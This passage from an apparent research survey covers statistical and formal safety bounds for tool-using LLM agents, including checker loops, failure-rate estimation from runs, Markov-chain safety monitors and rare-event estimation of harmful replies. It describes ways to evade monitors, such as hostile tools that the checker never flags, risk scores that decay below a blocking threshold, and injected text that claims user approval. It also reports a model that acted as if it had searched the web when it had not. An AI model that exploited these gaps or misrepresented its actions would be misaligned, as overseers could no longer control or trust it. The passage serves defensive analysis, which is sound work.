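expected invisible unauthorised actions ≤ m/d

The limit on visible actions follows from counting. At the last check that lets the agent continue, the count is at most B − 1. At most m more calls can run before the next check, so the count never exceeds B − 1 + m. This argument uses no probabilities and no language model, so the limit holds even if an attacker completely controls the checker.

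Each iteration that contains an invisible action ends the loop with probability at least d, given everything before it. The number of such iterations, including the one that the checker flags, is therefore at most 1/d on average, which is the average number of tosses needed to get heads from a coin that lands heads with probability d. Each of these iterations contains at most m actions, so the loop takes at most m/d invisible actions on average.

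With a budget of 3, at most 2 actions per iteration and a detection probability of 0.5, there are at most 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 visible actions, and the expected number of invisible actions is at most 2/0.5 = 4. The expected total is therefore at most 8, whether the loop runs for 20 iterations or 20,000. The bound adds nothing for the first four iterations, since at most 8 actions can occur in them anyway.

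The theorem bounds the expected number of failures, not the probability of at least one. That probability can't exceed the expected number, so a bound below 1 would limit it too. But B and m are whole numbers of at least 1 and d is at most 1, so the bound is never below 2. An agent that leaks a file in the first iteration of every run can satisfy all three assumptions. The result is therefore useful for harms an organisation can absorb a few times, such as small mistaken payments, but of little use for a harm that must never happen.

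Wu and colleagues describe the detection floor as the only empirical input. They tested it with adaptive attackers who knew the defence. In the worst variant, the system mitigated 50.8% of attempts, or 39.2% when the checker was the same model as the agent. These rates cover attempts of all kinds, so they are not estimates of d. If d were 0.392, the total in the example would rise from 8 to 9.1, and at 0.05 it would be 44. If a hostile tool can exploit even one kind of invisible action that the checker never flags, d is 0 and the bound on invisible actions disappears. The operator can reduce that exposure by writing narrower rules, which make some invisible actions visible.

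LoopHarness also keeps a separate risk score, and a test showed that attacks can succeed once that score decays below the blocking threshold. In the test, suspicious evidence raised the score to 0.8, each quiet iteration multiplied it by 0.7, and the system blocked a sensitive task while the score was at least 0.5. After one quiet iteration the score was 0.56 and no attack succeeded, but after two it was 0.392 and 97.0% of attacks succeeded. A score that never decayed stopped every attack, even after four quiet iterations, but it also let attackers disrupt the agents' work. When attackers tried only to trigger the permanent block, no agent finished all of its tasks.

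### Expected attempts at a steady success rate

The coin-throwing argument also works in the agent's favour when the agent can retry after a failure. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) analyses a language model that writes software and sends it to a verifier, a program that checks it mathematically. The four stages are generating code, compiling it, finding facts that stay true throughout each loop in the code, and completing the final proof. The paper assumes that each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ and that a failed stage is retried. One stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or 8 attempts at δ = 0.5.

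If δ is only a lower bound on the success probability given the history, the expected number of attempts is at most 4/δ. An average success rate doesn't justify this bound. Suppose the model has a 0.5 chance of success per attempt at every stage of nine tasks in ten, but can never pass the first stage of the tenth. Its average success rate on first attempts at the first stage is 45%, but the expected number of attempts on a randomly chosen task is infinite. Differences between runs lower the total risk when repetition adds risk, as in the retry examples, but they raise the expected number of attempts when the model repeats a stage until it succeeds.

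Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 simulated trials closely matched the theory, with a mean of 39.876 attempts against a predicted 40 at δ = 0.1. The simulations drew the number of attempts from the same model that the theorem assumes, so they check the arithmetic but not whether real language models keep δ constant, which the paper lists as a simplification. A hostile compiler could make δ zero by rejecting everything. The theorem also assumes that the verifier is honest and limits only the time until it accepts, so if a hostile verifier accepted everything, the process would finish quickly with worthless proofs.

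### Accumulated error over a chain of tools

A chain of tool calls can also degrade gradually. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) give each of the agent's responses a distortion score from 0 to 1 that measures how far it departs from the facts it should contain. They add the scores over T calls and analyze how far the total can stray from its expected value.

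They assume that the influence of one response on later ones shrinks by a constant factor β per step, with βB < 1, where B is the number of later queries that one response can directly affect. As the agent works, imagine an observer who keeps updating a forecast of the final total. Each new response can move that forecast by at most

c = 1 + α/(1 − βB)

where α, at most 1, measures how sensitive later responses are to a change in this one. A standard inequality for such forecasts, due to Azuma, then shows that with probability at least 1 − η the total exceeds its expected value by less than

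c · √(2T · ln(1/η))

The allowed excess grows with the square root of T, so it shrinks relative to T as the chain gets longer, but it can still be large in practice. At the fitted decay of about 0.7, with no branching and the largest permitted α, c is about 4.3. At 95% confidence, the allowed excess is then greater than T for every chain of up to 112 calls. The total can never exceed T, so the bound rules nothing out at these lengths. The experiments stopped at 60 calls, and Fan and colleagues compared the results with narrower bands based on the dependence they measured.

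The measured distortion totals rose by about 0.5 per call, reaching 5.26 after ten calls for one small model and 4.92 for another. Each call's score is capped at 1, so the total cannot grow faster than linearly, yet Fan and colleagues present linear growth as ruling out an exponential blow-up. The result also does not bound the probability of failure, because an agent that gets one digit of an account number wrong may have a tiny distortion score and still send money to a stranger.

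The experiments used deterministic tools with cached responses. A poster by the same team, *Provably Reliable Tool-Using LLM Agents*, leaves live tools, which can fail or change behaviour, to future work. A hostile tool can break the decay assumption by returning an instruction that takes effect only at the fiftieth call. It can also push every score to 1, and the total would still grow linearly.

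### The case for deterministic environments

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, use the compounding formula to argue that the environment should change. If each step of a six-step purchase succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time, and at 0.8 per step this falls to 26%. They say services for agents should give stable answers to repeated queries, rank results faithfully by relevance, let agents check each result against an independent source, and respond within a stated time.

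The per-step probability measures correctness, not repeatability. A service that always returns the same wrong price is perfectly repeatable, but its probability of success is zero. Two independent attempts per step would raise the success rate of the purchase from 53% to 94%, but if the service is deterministic in the ordinary sense, the second attempt only repeats the first answer.

When steps are correlated, success can fall more slowly than exponentially with length even if no share of sessions is perfectly reliable, contrary to Ding and Wang's claim. Suppose each session has its own success probability per step, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of completing k steps is then 1/(k + 1), or 4.8% for 20 steps. If every session instead had the average probability of 0.5 per step, the chance of completing 20 steps would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

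The proposal makes sense for accidental faults, since an engineer can reproduce and repair an error that occurs every time. Against an attacker, repeatability stops someone from succeeding by resending a blocked message, but it also lets someone who finds a message that works reuse it on every agent with the same safeguard. Ding and Wang's definition of a deterministic environment excludes adversarial reordering of results, so their argument does not cover a search service that reorders its results dishonestly.

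## Estimating failure probabilities from recorded runs

The calculations so far assume known probabilities, such as a 5% risk of a leak from each hostile page. Operators rarely know these probabilities, so they have to estimate them by running the agent many times and counting failures. The count can give a valid upper limit on the failure probability without a model of how the tools work, but only for runs like the recorded ones.

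### From a clean record to an upper limit

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs without entering the unsafe set. If every run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. At p = 1% that chance is only 0.004%, so a rate of 1% is hard to reconcile with the record. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which N clean runs would have a chance of exactly 5%:

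(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For 1,000 runs this gives 0.299%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/N when N is large.

Up to 5% of samples give a limit that is too low. When 1% of pages are hostile, the web-reading agent leaks the file in 2.94% of its 20-iteration runs. About 3.8% of samples of 110 runs would contain no leak and give a limit of 2.7%, which is below the true rate. An analyst with such a sample has no way to tell that the limit is too low.

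The 95% guarantee no longer holds when a developer chooses among several samples. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent, each of which fails in 0.3% of runs, and releases one that completes 1,000 runs without a failure. Each version has about a 5% chance of doing so, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The developer can test the chosen version again on fresh runs, or divide the 5% among the 20 versions, which raises the upper limit on the failure probability of a version with no failures to 0.60%.

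For k failures in N runs, the standard limit is the one that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson devised. The upper limit p_U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a chance of 5%:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs fail. With k = 0, only one term remains and the equation is the one above. A two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05 and adds a lower limit p_L, the rate at which k or more failures would have a chance of 2.5%:

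Σ (i = k to N) C(N, i) · p_Lⁱ · (1 − p_L)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

For 10 failures in 10,000 runs, the interval is 0.048% to 0.184%. If k is 0, the lower limit is simply 0.

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit from 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4.7 million |
| 5 | 1.05% | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 1.69% | 17.0 million |

An operator needs about three million runs without a failure to support a bound of one in a million. If each run takes a minute and costs ten cents, the runs cost $300,000 in total and take 50 hours with a thousand agents working in parallel. Running that many trials is impractical for tasks that take an agent a day.

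The operator also has to recognise failures correctly. If a checker misses one leak in five at random, 1,000 runs with no detected leak put an upper limit of 0.37% on the probability of a leak in a run. If it always misses one kind of leak, the runs put no limit on the probability of that kind.

### ProbGuard: learning a Markov chain from traces

Counting failures uses only how each run ended. *ProbGuard* describes a monitor that also uses the steps within each run, so it can estimate the risk of failure from the agent's current state.

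An engineer first writes a set of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the situation. In one household example, they are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether a time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is one state of the model. The state is unsafe when the stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen and the time limit has passed. The engineer removes impossible combinations and lists the transitions that could physically occur.

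A program then counts transitions in the recorded traces. In the example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 16.85%. Raw frequencies would assign zero to any transition that no trace contains, even one that leads to a fire. The program therefore adds a constant α, set to 1, to the count of every possible transition:

P̂(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢ·α)

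where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i. If the agent left a state 30 times and never took one of two possible transitions, that transition gets a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. This avoids a false zero, but the 3.1% is a product of the smoothing rule. Thirty moves without the transition are compatible at 95% confidence with any rate up to 9.5%.

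The result is a finite Markov chain. PRISM computes the probability of remaining safe from each state, and the monitor intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold θ. It can stop the agent, or it can add a warning to the prompt and let the agent choose again.

### The PAC condition and its price

*ProbGuard* measures the quality of the learned chain with a criterion called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let M be the true chain, M̂ the learned one, and P(safe) the probability that a run never enters the unsafe set. For an error ε and a confidence level 1 − δ, the learned chain is PAC-correct if

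Pr( |P_M̂(safe) − P_M(safe)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability covers the random sampling of traces. To reach this, the algorithm keeps collecting traces until every state i satisfies

nᵢ ≥ (1.1·B)² · (2/ε²) · log(2/δ′) · [ 1/4 − ( maxⱼ |1/2 − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ| − 2ε/3 )² ]

with δ′ = δ/|S|, where |S| is the number of states in the learned chain. The factor B, which the algorithm computes from that chain, measures how much small errors in single transitions can grow in the probability for a whole run. With four states, B = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and even splits between two successors, the condition requires about 300 visits to each state.

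This formula doesn't match the paper's proof. The proof takes the largest requirement over the possible next states, while the printed formula takes the maximum inside the bracket. For a state whose successors have frequencies of 50%, 48% and 2%, the proof's version requires about three times as many visits, so it is safer to use.

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household models need between 530 and 100,000 traces. In the driving models, the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, which makes B between ten million and a hundred million and the condition impractical to meet. For driving, *ProbGuard* therefore drops the smoothing and uses a weaker theorem, which covers only the one safety property the monitor checks and needs 185 to 1,016 traces. All the experiments used 30 traces per scenario or task, so none of the results below has a PAC guarantee, as the paper acknowledges.

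Even a certified model would give only a coarse estimate. With an error of 0.1, the true failure probability could be as high as 10% when the learned chain gives zero, whereas 530 clean runs alone would limit the overall failure probability to 0.56%. Counting failures is therefore better for operators who only want the overall figure. The learned chain is useful because it gives a prediction at every step, while there is still time to act.

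### Driving and household results

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In all seven scenarios, the monitor warned before the car broke a traffic law or crashed. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest warning is useless in practice because the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to compute a prediction. The false-alarm rate was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7, the setting that produced the longest warning in any test, 38.66 seconds.

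The household tests used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home.

| Monitor | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

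Warning the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline task completion. Stopping it at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent finished only about one task in ten.

The threshold does not bound the remaining risk. At θ = 0.9 the monitor acts whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%, yet 14.07% of the warned runs were still unsafe. A warning leaves the next action to the language model, and the learned chain describes an agent that never received warnings. The predictions also depend on the predicates containing everything relevant to what happens next.

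### AgentGuard: learning while the agent runs

*ProbGuard* builds its model before deployment and does not update it afterwards. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a system that keeps updating its model during deployment, and demonstrates it on RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. Developers define states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Every tool call adds a transition to the record, and a background program uses the transition frequencies to build a Markov decision process, which it passes to the model checker Storm. Storm can compute the maximum probability of a successful fix or the minimum expected number of cycles to completion. A very high number of cycles suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop.

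This MDP leaves the agent's choice of actions open and assigns estimated probabilities to the tools' responses. The maximum probability of success is therefore the probability for an agent that always chooses the best action, and RepairAgent may do worse. An operator who wants a failure bound can compute the maximum probability of failure instead. That bound holds whatever actions the agent chooses, but it assumes that the tools respond randomly with fixed frequencies.

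Koohestani does not say how many observations the model needs. If a tool has worked on its first three calls, the observed frequency of failure is zero, but the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is 63%. Continuous learning lets the model follow a tool whose behaviour changes. However, if an operator compares each new estimate with a threshold, random fluctuations are more likely to cross it at some point, so a 95% limit calculated for a single check has less than 95% confidence over repeated checks.

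### Events rarer than the sample contains

Researchers have tried to estimate failure rates far below 3/N by using more information than whether each run failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a language model's reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful reply may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and in some cases a program can compute it from the model's token probabilities without waiting for a harmful reply.

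Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that for large n the score of Q(n) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to larger n. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 10⁻² for Q(10,000) and 10⁻¹ for Q(100,000). Among 100,000 such queries in deployment, one would then be expected to succeed about a tenth of the time, even though the most dangerous of 1,000 test queries succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts.

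The tests covered requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and used at most 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000. Forecasts of the most dangerous query's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. An upper bound at 95% confidence should be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts are useful as warnings but are not bounds. The forecasts also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

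Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate elicitation probabilities for harmful replies in general, where Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful text. The method is importance sampling. A program alters the model's internal activations to make harmful replies common, draws samples from this unsafe version, and multiplies each harmful sample by

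(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

If a harmful reply has probability 10⁻⁶ under the original model and 10⁻² under the unsafe version, each time the unsafe version produces that reply counts as 10⁻⁴ of a failure. On small open models, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful reply.

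*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training the altered version, and estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. The models were small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, because repeating the estimates for hundreds of events to measure how much they vary takes a lot of sampling. On the smaller model, GPT-2, the error for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ stayed within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) in 95% of repeated estimates, averaged over events. If the estimate is 10⁻⁸, the true probability could therefore be 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

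Other methods break a rare event into steps. If a run must pass four stages to fail, and each has a 10% chance given the one before, the failure probability is 10⁻⁴. A program can estimate each 10% from a few hundred samples by restarting from the runs that got furthest. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to unfinished replies, moving the sampling effort toward those that seem most likely to end in the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of extremely long output from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only the models' replies. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as deployment rates, because their prompts come from an artificial distribution.

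A low estimate from any of these methods needs more caution than a clean record of ordinary runs. Parulekar and Liu warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that estimators can collapse to zero for the rarest events. When Yang and colleagues tested the sampling method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), it recorded no hits on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. A thousand ordinary runs without a failure support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure probability. Samples from an altered model support such a limit only if the analyst can cap the weights, because the original model may fail in a way that the altered one almost never does.

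The main gap in applying these methods to agents is that they don't account for how tools behave. Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed and measure only the randomness in the language model's output. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to conversations with a simulated user. An agent could similarly be tested with simulated tools, but the estimate would then describe the agent's risk with the simulator, and it would miss any rare tool fault that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

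### When runs are not independent

The formula for a record with no failures assumes that runs are independent. Suppose an operator records 100 runs on each of ten days, and any cause of failure, such as a faulty software update at a tool's provider, affects every run that day. A thousand clean runs then count as only ten independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 0.30% to 25.9%. The formula still gives a valid bound if N is the number of independent groups, in this case days.

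Repeating the same tasks causes a similar problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents built on 15 language models five times on each task, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. The tasks were 165 general research questions from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service cases from another called τ-bench. For a task with observed success rate p̂, their measure of outcome consistency is

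(2p̂ − 1)²

which is 1 if all five runs end the same way and 0.36 if one of the five differs. They average it over tasks.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, meaning that agents often solved a task on some runs but not on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but performed them in different orders, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability, which includes consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own failures, improved only slightly.

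These results make single-run tests hard to trust, and even five runs are too few to rule out frequent failure. An agent that passes a task five times out of five could still fail it up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence. Repeating the same tasks is also no substitute for testing more of them. If 1,000 clean runs consist of 200 tasks with five runs each, and the agent always does the same thing on a given task, the upper limit on its failure rate for a new task is 1.5%. The usual limit of 0.30% for 1,000 clean runs would apply only if all tasks carried the same risk and the repeated runs were independent.

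Dependence among later runs is less of a problem. If the true failure rate is at most 0.3%, 10,000 deployed runs produce at most 30 failures on average, regardless of how the runs are related, though the failures may all occur close together.

### When the tools behave differently later

A failure rate estimated from recorded runs reflects the tools as they were during the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how well such estimates predicted later behaviour at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted the same kinds in real traffic. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

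The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since two cases in 100,000 replies, for example, would give a 95% upper limit of 6.3 per 100,000.

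Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main problem was that their sampling system differed from the one in production, and they have since fixed this. Realistic tools are still difficult to simulate because a tool's reply often depends on files and services outside the conversation.

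In another experiment, on about 120,000 records of employees' coding sessions, a language model imitated the tools. A second model was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, the matching code, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. However, a simulation can look right in nearly every run and still omit a rare but important fault.

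If the operator can limit how much has changed, part of the bound survives. Suppose at most a fraction r of deployed runs meet conditions unlike those in the test, and the other runs have a failure probability of at most 0.3%. The overall failure probability is then at most

(1 − r) × 0.3% + r

which is about 1.3% for r = 1%. Without a limit on r, the bound is 100%. Such a limit is hard to justify for a general-purpose agent, which can meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that there is no fixed distribution of tasks over which to average a failure rate.

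### When someone chooses the inputs

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 clean runs contained a hostile page. The operator's limit of 0.30% applies to the whole mixture of runs. The limit for runs with a hostile page is 13.9%, because it is based on only those 20 runs. If an attacker places such a page in every run, the 13.9% limit applies. If the attacker writes a new page after studying the agent, neither limit applies, and the recorded attacks give only a lower limit on the worst-case failure probability.

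Rewording a question can change the estimated probability of a harmful reply by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues asked another language model for 25 rewordings of each of about 300 harmful questions, without asking it to make them more effective. For one question, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the most dangerous rewording. A million runs of the original wording without a harmful reply would have supported an upper limit of three in a million, but that limit would not apply to someone who can try 25 rewordings and use the most dangerous one.

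A statistical bound can cover such an attacker if the operator knows every option the attacker has and tests each one. With 25 wordings, the operator divides the 5% allowed chance of error by 25 and runs each wording 1,000 times. If none of the 25,000 runs fails, the failure probability is at most 0.62% for every wording at once, with 95% confidence, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker picks or why. The number of runs needed grows quickly in a loop. If each of 20 iterations can return one of two fixed kinds of page, there are about a million possible sequences, and running each 1,000 times would take about a billion runs.

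## What the finite model leaves out

PRISM and Storm compute failure probabilities for a finite model, but an operator needs a bound for the running agent. To build the model, an analyst maps every possible transcript to one of a small number of states, which removes any differences between transcripts in the same state. The bound holds for the agent only if the analyst accounts for those differences correctly.

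### When two situations can share a state

A configuration is everything about the real system at one moment, including the transcript, the stored files and the state of the tools. An abstraction α maps each configuration c to an abstract state α(c) in a finite set. For a flight-booking agent, α might keep only which details the agent has collected and whether the user has confirmed the booking.

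Koohestani and colleagues call an abstraction exact for control if configurations that share an abstract state always allow the same moves. Write c –a/u→ d for a step in which the agent starts in configuration c, receives the perception a, takes the action u and ends in configuration d. Whenever α(c) = α(c′), every perception a must satisfy

{(α(d), u) : c –a/u→ d} = {(α(d′), u) : c′ –a/u→ d′}

In words, after the same perception, both configurations allow the same combinations of action and next abstract state.

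This condition concerns which moves are possible, not how likely they are. Suppose hostile instructions in the transcript raise the chance of a leak at the next step from 0.001 to 0.05. The agent can leak or carry on in either case, so an analyst can merge them without violating the condition. Exactness is enough for the paper's result about which traces can occur. But a Markov chain is guaranteed to reproduce the agent's probabilities only if merged configurations also give each combination the same probability. Language models rarely meet this stricter condition, because even a small change in the transcript alters the probabilities of the next tokens.

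### Averaging the differences or leaving them open

For example, an agent might clear old files from a server. The analyst's model uses one abstract state, "about to delete", whether or not a backup exists. Deletion never causes a loss if there is a backup, but otherwise it destroys something important with probability 0.5. In the recorded runs, the backup was missing on 2% of visits to this state.

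Weighting the two cases by how often they occurred gives a failure probability of 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. But a hostile backup service could report success every time without saving anything. The agent would then always delete without a backup, and the failure probability would be 50%.

More runs of the same kind would make the 1% more precise, but it would still describe only the recorded mixture.

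Alternatively, the model can keep both behaviours as an open choice. It is then an MDP whose scheduler decides whether the backup exists, and its worst-case failure probability is 50%. This upper bound holds no matter who controls the backup.

The same reasoning works for any number of steps. Let Vₙ(c) be the highest probability that the real system, starting in configuration c, enters the unsafe set within n steps, and let V̂ₙ(α(c)) be the same quantity for the model. The model's value is never lower than the real one if two requirements hold:

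- Every unsafe configuration maps to an unsafe abstract state.
- Every abstract state offers the scheduler each option available in any of its configurations, with the same probabilities.

With no steps left, the first requirement is enough. Now suppose the claim holds for n − 1 steps, and take any option that leads from c to d with probability P(d | c). Then

Σ P(d | c) · Vₙ₋₁(d) ≤ Σ P(d | c) · V̂ₙ₋₁(α(d)) ≤ V̂ₙ(α(c))

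The first inequality is the claim for n − 1 steps. The second holds because the model's scheduler can pick the same option. Averaging breaks the second inequality because it replaces the option whose failure probability is 0.5 with one whose failure probability is 0.01.

An averaged model can also be wrong when nobody is hostile. If the agent makes ten deletions per run, the averaged chain gives a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. But if the backup is either present or missing for a whole run, the true risk is about 2% across all runs and 99.9% for a customer who never has a backup. *ProbGuard* averages in this way because it learns its chain by counting moves between abstract states.

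### Proving that a model is safe to use

Analysts often simplify a model further, for instance by rounding probabilities, and must then prove that the simplified model's worst case is still an upper bound on the failure probability. They usually do this with a simulation relation, which Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch adapted in the 1990s to systems with both random and nondeterministic choices.

A simulation relation is a set of pairs, each containing a real configuration and an abstract state. For every pair and every option in the real configuration, the abstract state must have a matching option. Two options match if the analyst can divide the probability of each real outcome among abstract states paired with it, so that the total each abstract state receives equals its probability under the model's option. If the relation pairs the two starting points, and pairs unsafe configurations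 only with unsafe states, the model's worst-case failure probability is at least as high as the real system's.

The averaged model fails this test. Without a backup, the real system loses files with probability 0.5, and all of that probability must be paired with unsafe abstract states. The averaged option gives those states a probability of only 0.01, so no such pairing exists. A model that rounds the 0.5 up to 0.6 can pass, because the extra 0.1 may be paired with safe outcomes.

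For finite models, a computer can search for such a relation. According to *Flow Faster*, a model satisfies a specification written as a probabilistic automaton if the specification simulates the model. The usual algorithms start with too many pairs of states and remove those that fail the simulation condition. A language model has no readable table of transitions for these algorithms to use, so for an agent somebody has to justify the options by other means.

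### Tightening a bound that is too high

A bound can be needlessly high when the model leaves differences between environments open. Suppose a task has two steps, and whether a backup exists is fixed for the whole run. Without a backup, the first step loses files with probability 0.5 and the second is harmless. With a backup, the first step is harmless, but the second restores old data over newer work with probability 0.5. The real risk is 0.5 either way. If the model doesn't track whether a backup exists, its scheduler can choose "no backup" for the first step and "backup" for the second, which gives a bound of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

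*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) addresses this problem with a loop that starts with a coarse model and refines it when a counterexample turns out to be invalid. Suppose the operator tolerates a risk of 60%. The first model fails, and the program returns the scheduler that reached 75% as a counterexample. The analyst sees that no real run can change the backup setting halfway, and so splits each merged state in two. The new model gives a risk of 50%, which is within the limit. If the counterexample had been possible in a real run, the analyst would have found a genuine fault.

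The CEGAR loop is harder to run on probabilistic models. In an ordinary program, a single forbidden run is a counterexample that an engineer can replay, whereas a counterexample in an MDP consists of a scheduler and enough runs to push the total probability over the limit. Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang report in *Probabilistic CEGAR* that applying the method to probabilistic systems raises "foundational questions".

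Agents add a further difficulty, because an analyst can discard a counterexample only by proving that it can't happen. The proof is easy when ordinary software fixes the backup setting. But when the counterexample depends on how a language model reacts to some text, failing to reproduce it in a thousand runs doesn't prove it impossible, so the analyst has to keep the higher figure.

### Context, free text and changing tools

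The transcript is probably the most important omission. A finite model of a booking agent may have states for choosing a destination, a date and a budget, but the language model's input also includes everything that earlier tools returned. A search result that contains "the user has already approved any price" can affect a decision ten steps later, even though the abstract state is the same as in a run without that text. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that their finite-state result holds only if no information outside the intended memory affects the agent's decisions.

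The context window makes the number of possible transcripts finite but too large to enumerate, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. An engineer can instead rebuild the prompt at every step from just the recorded destination, date and budget. The language model then receives only what the abstract state contains, as in the experiments of Gross and colleagues. This works only if each recorded value comes from a fixed list, because a free-text "destination" could carry the hostile sentence. The agent also loses any other information it might have used.

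Tool arguments cause a similar problem. Koohestani and colleagues assume that the analyst sorts an unlimited range of arguments into finitely many symbols, for example by treating all invalid inputs as one. If a user sets a limit of $500 and the model has a single symbol for "book", a $450 booking and a $2,000 booking lead to the same state. The analyst must then either call that state unsafe, which counts every booking as unsafe, or call it safe, which means the model no longer gives an upper bound on the failure probability. Using two symbols, for prices within and above the limit, solves this problem. Arguments that are programs or emails can't be divided so simply.

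Tools can also change after the model is built. If a provider's update raises the failure rate of a call from 0.1% to 5%, the model has no state for the new version. An analyst who knows the new behaviour in advance can include it as a nondeterministic choice. Otherwise, the operator can watch for results that are unlikely under the model, but the first sign of the change may be an irreversible failure.

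### Machines that replay past runs almost perfectly

A small model can fit an agent's recorded behaviour very closely. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turned the traces in twelve public datasets into finite-state machines. They labelled each message with an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and arranged the resulting sequences of activities in a tree. They then merged all points in the tree that followed the same activity, so the machine had one state per activity plus a starting state. Last, they dropped any transition that occurred only once, unless it was the only way out of its state.

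The machines have 7 to 43 states. Replay fitness is the share of steps for which the machine has a matching transition, averaged over traces. It was at least 0.997 on traces not used to build the machines. On a customer-service benchmark, one machine built from the traces of four language models replayed each model's traces perfectly.

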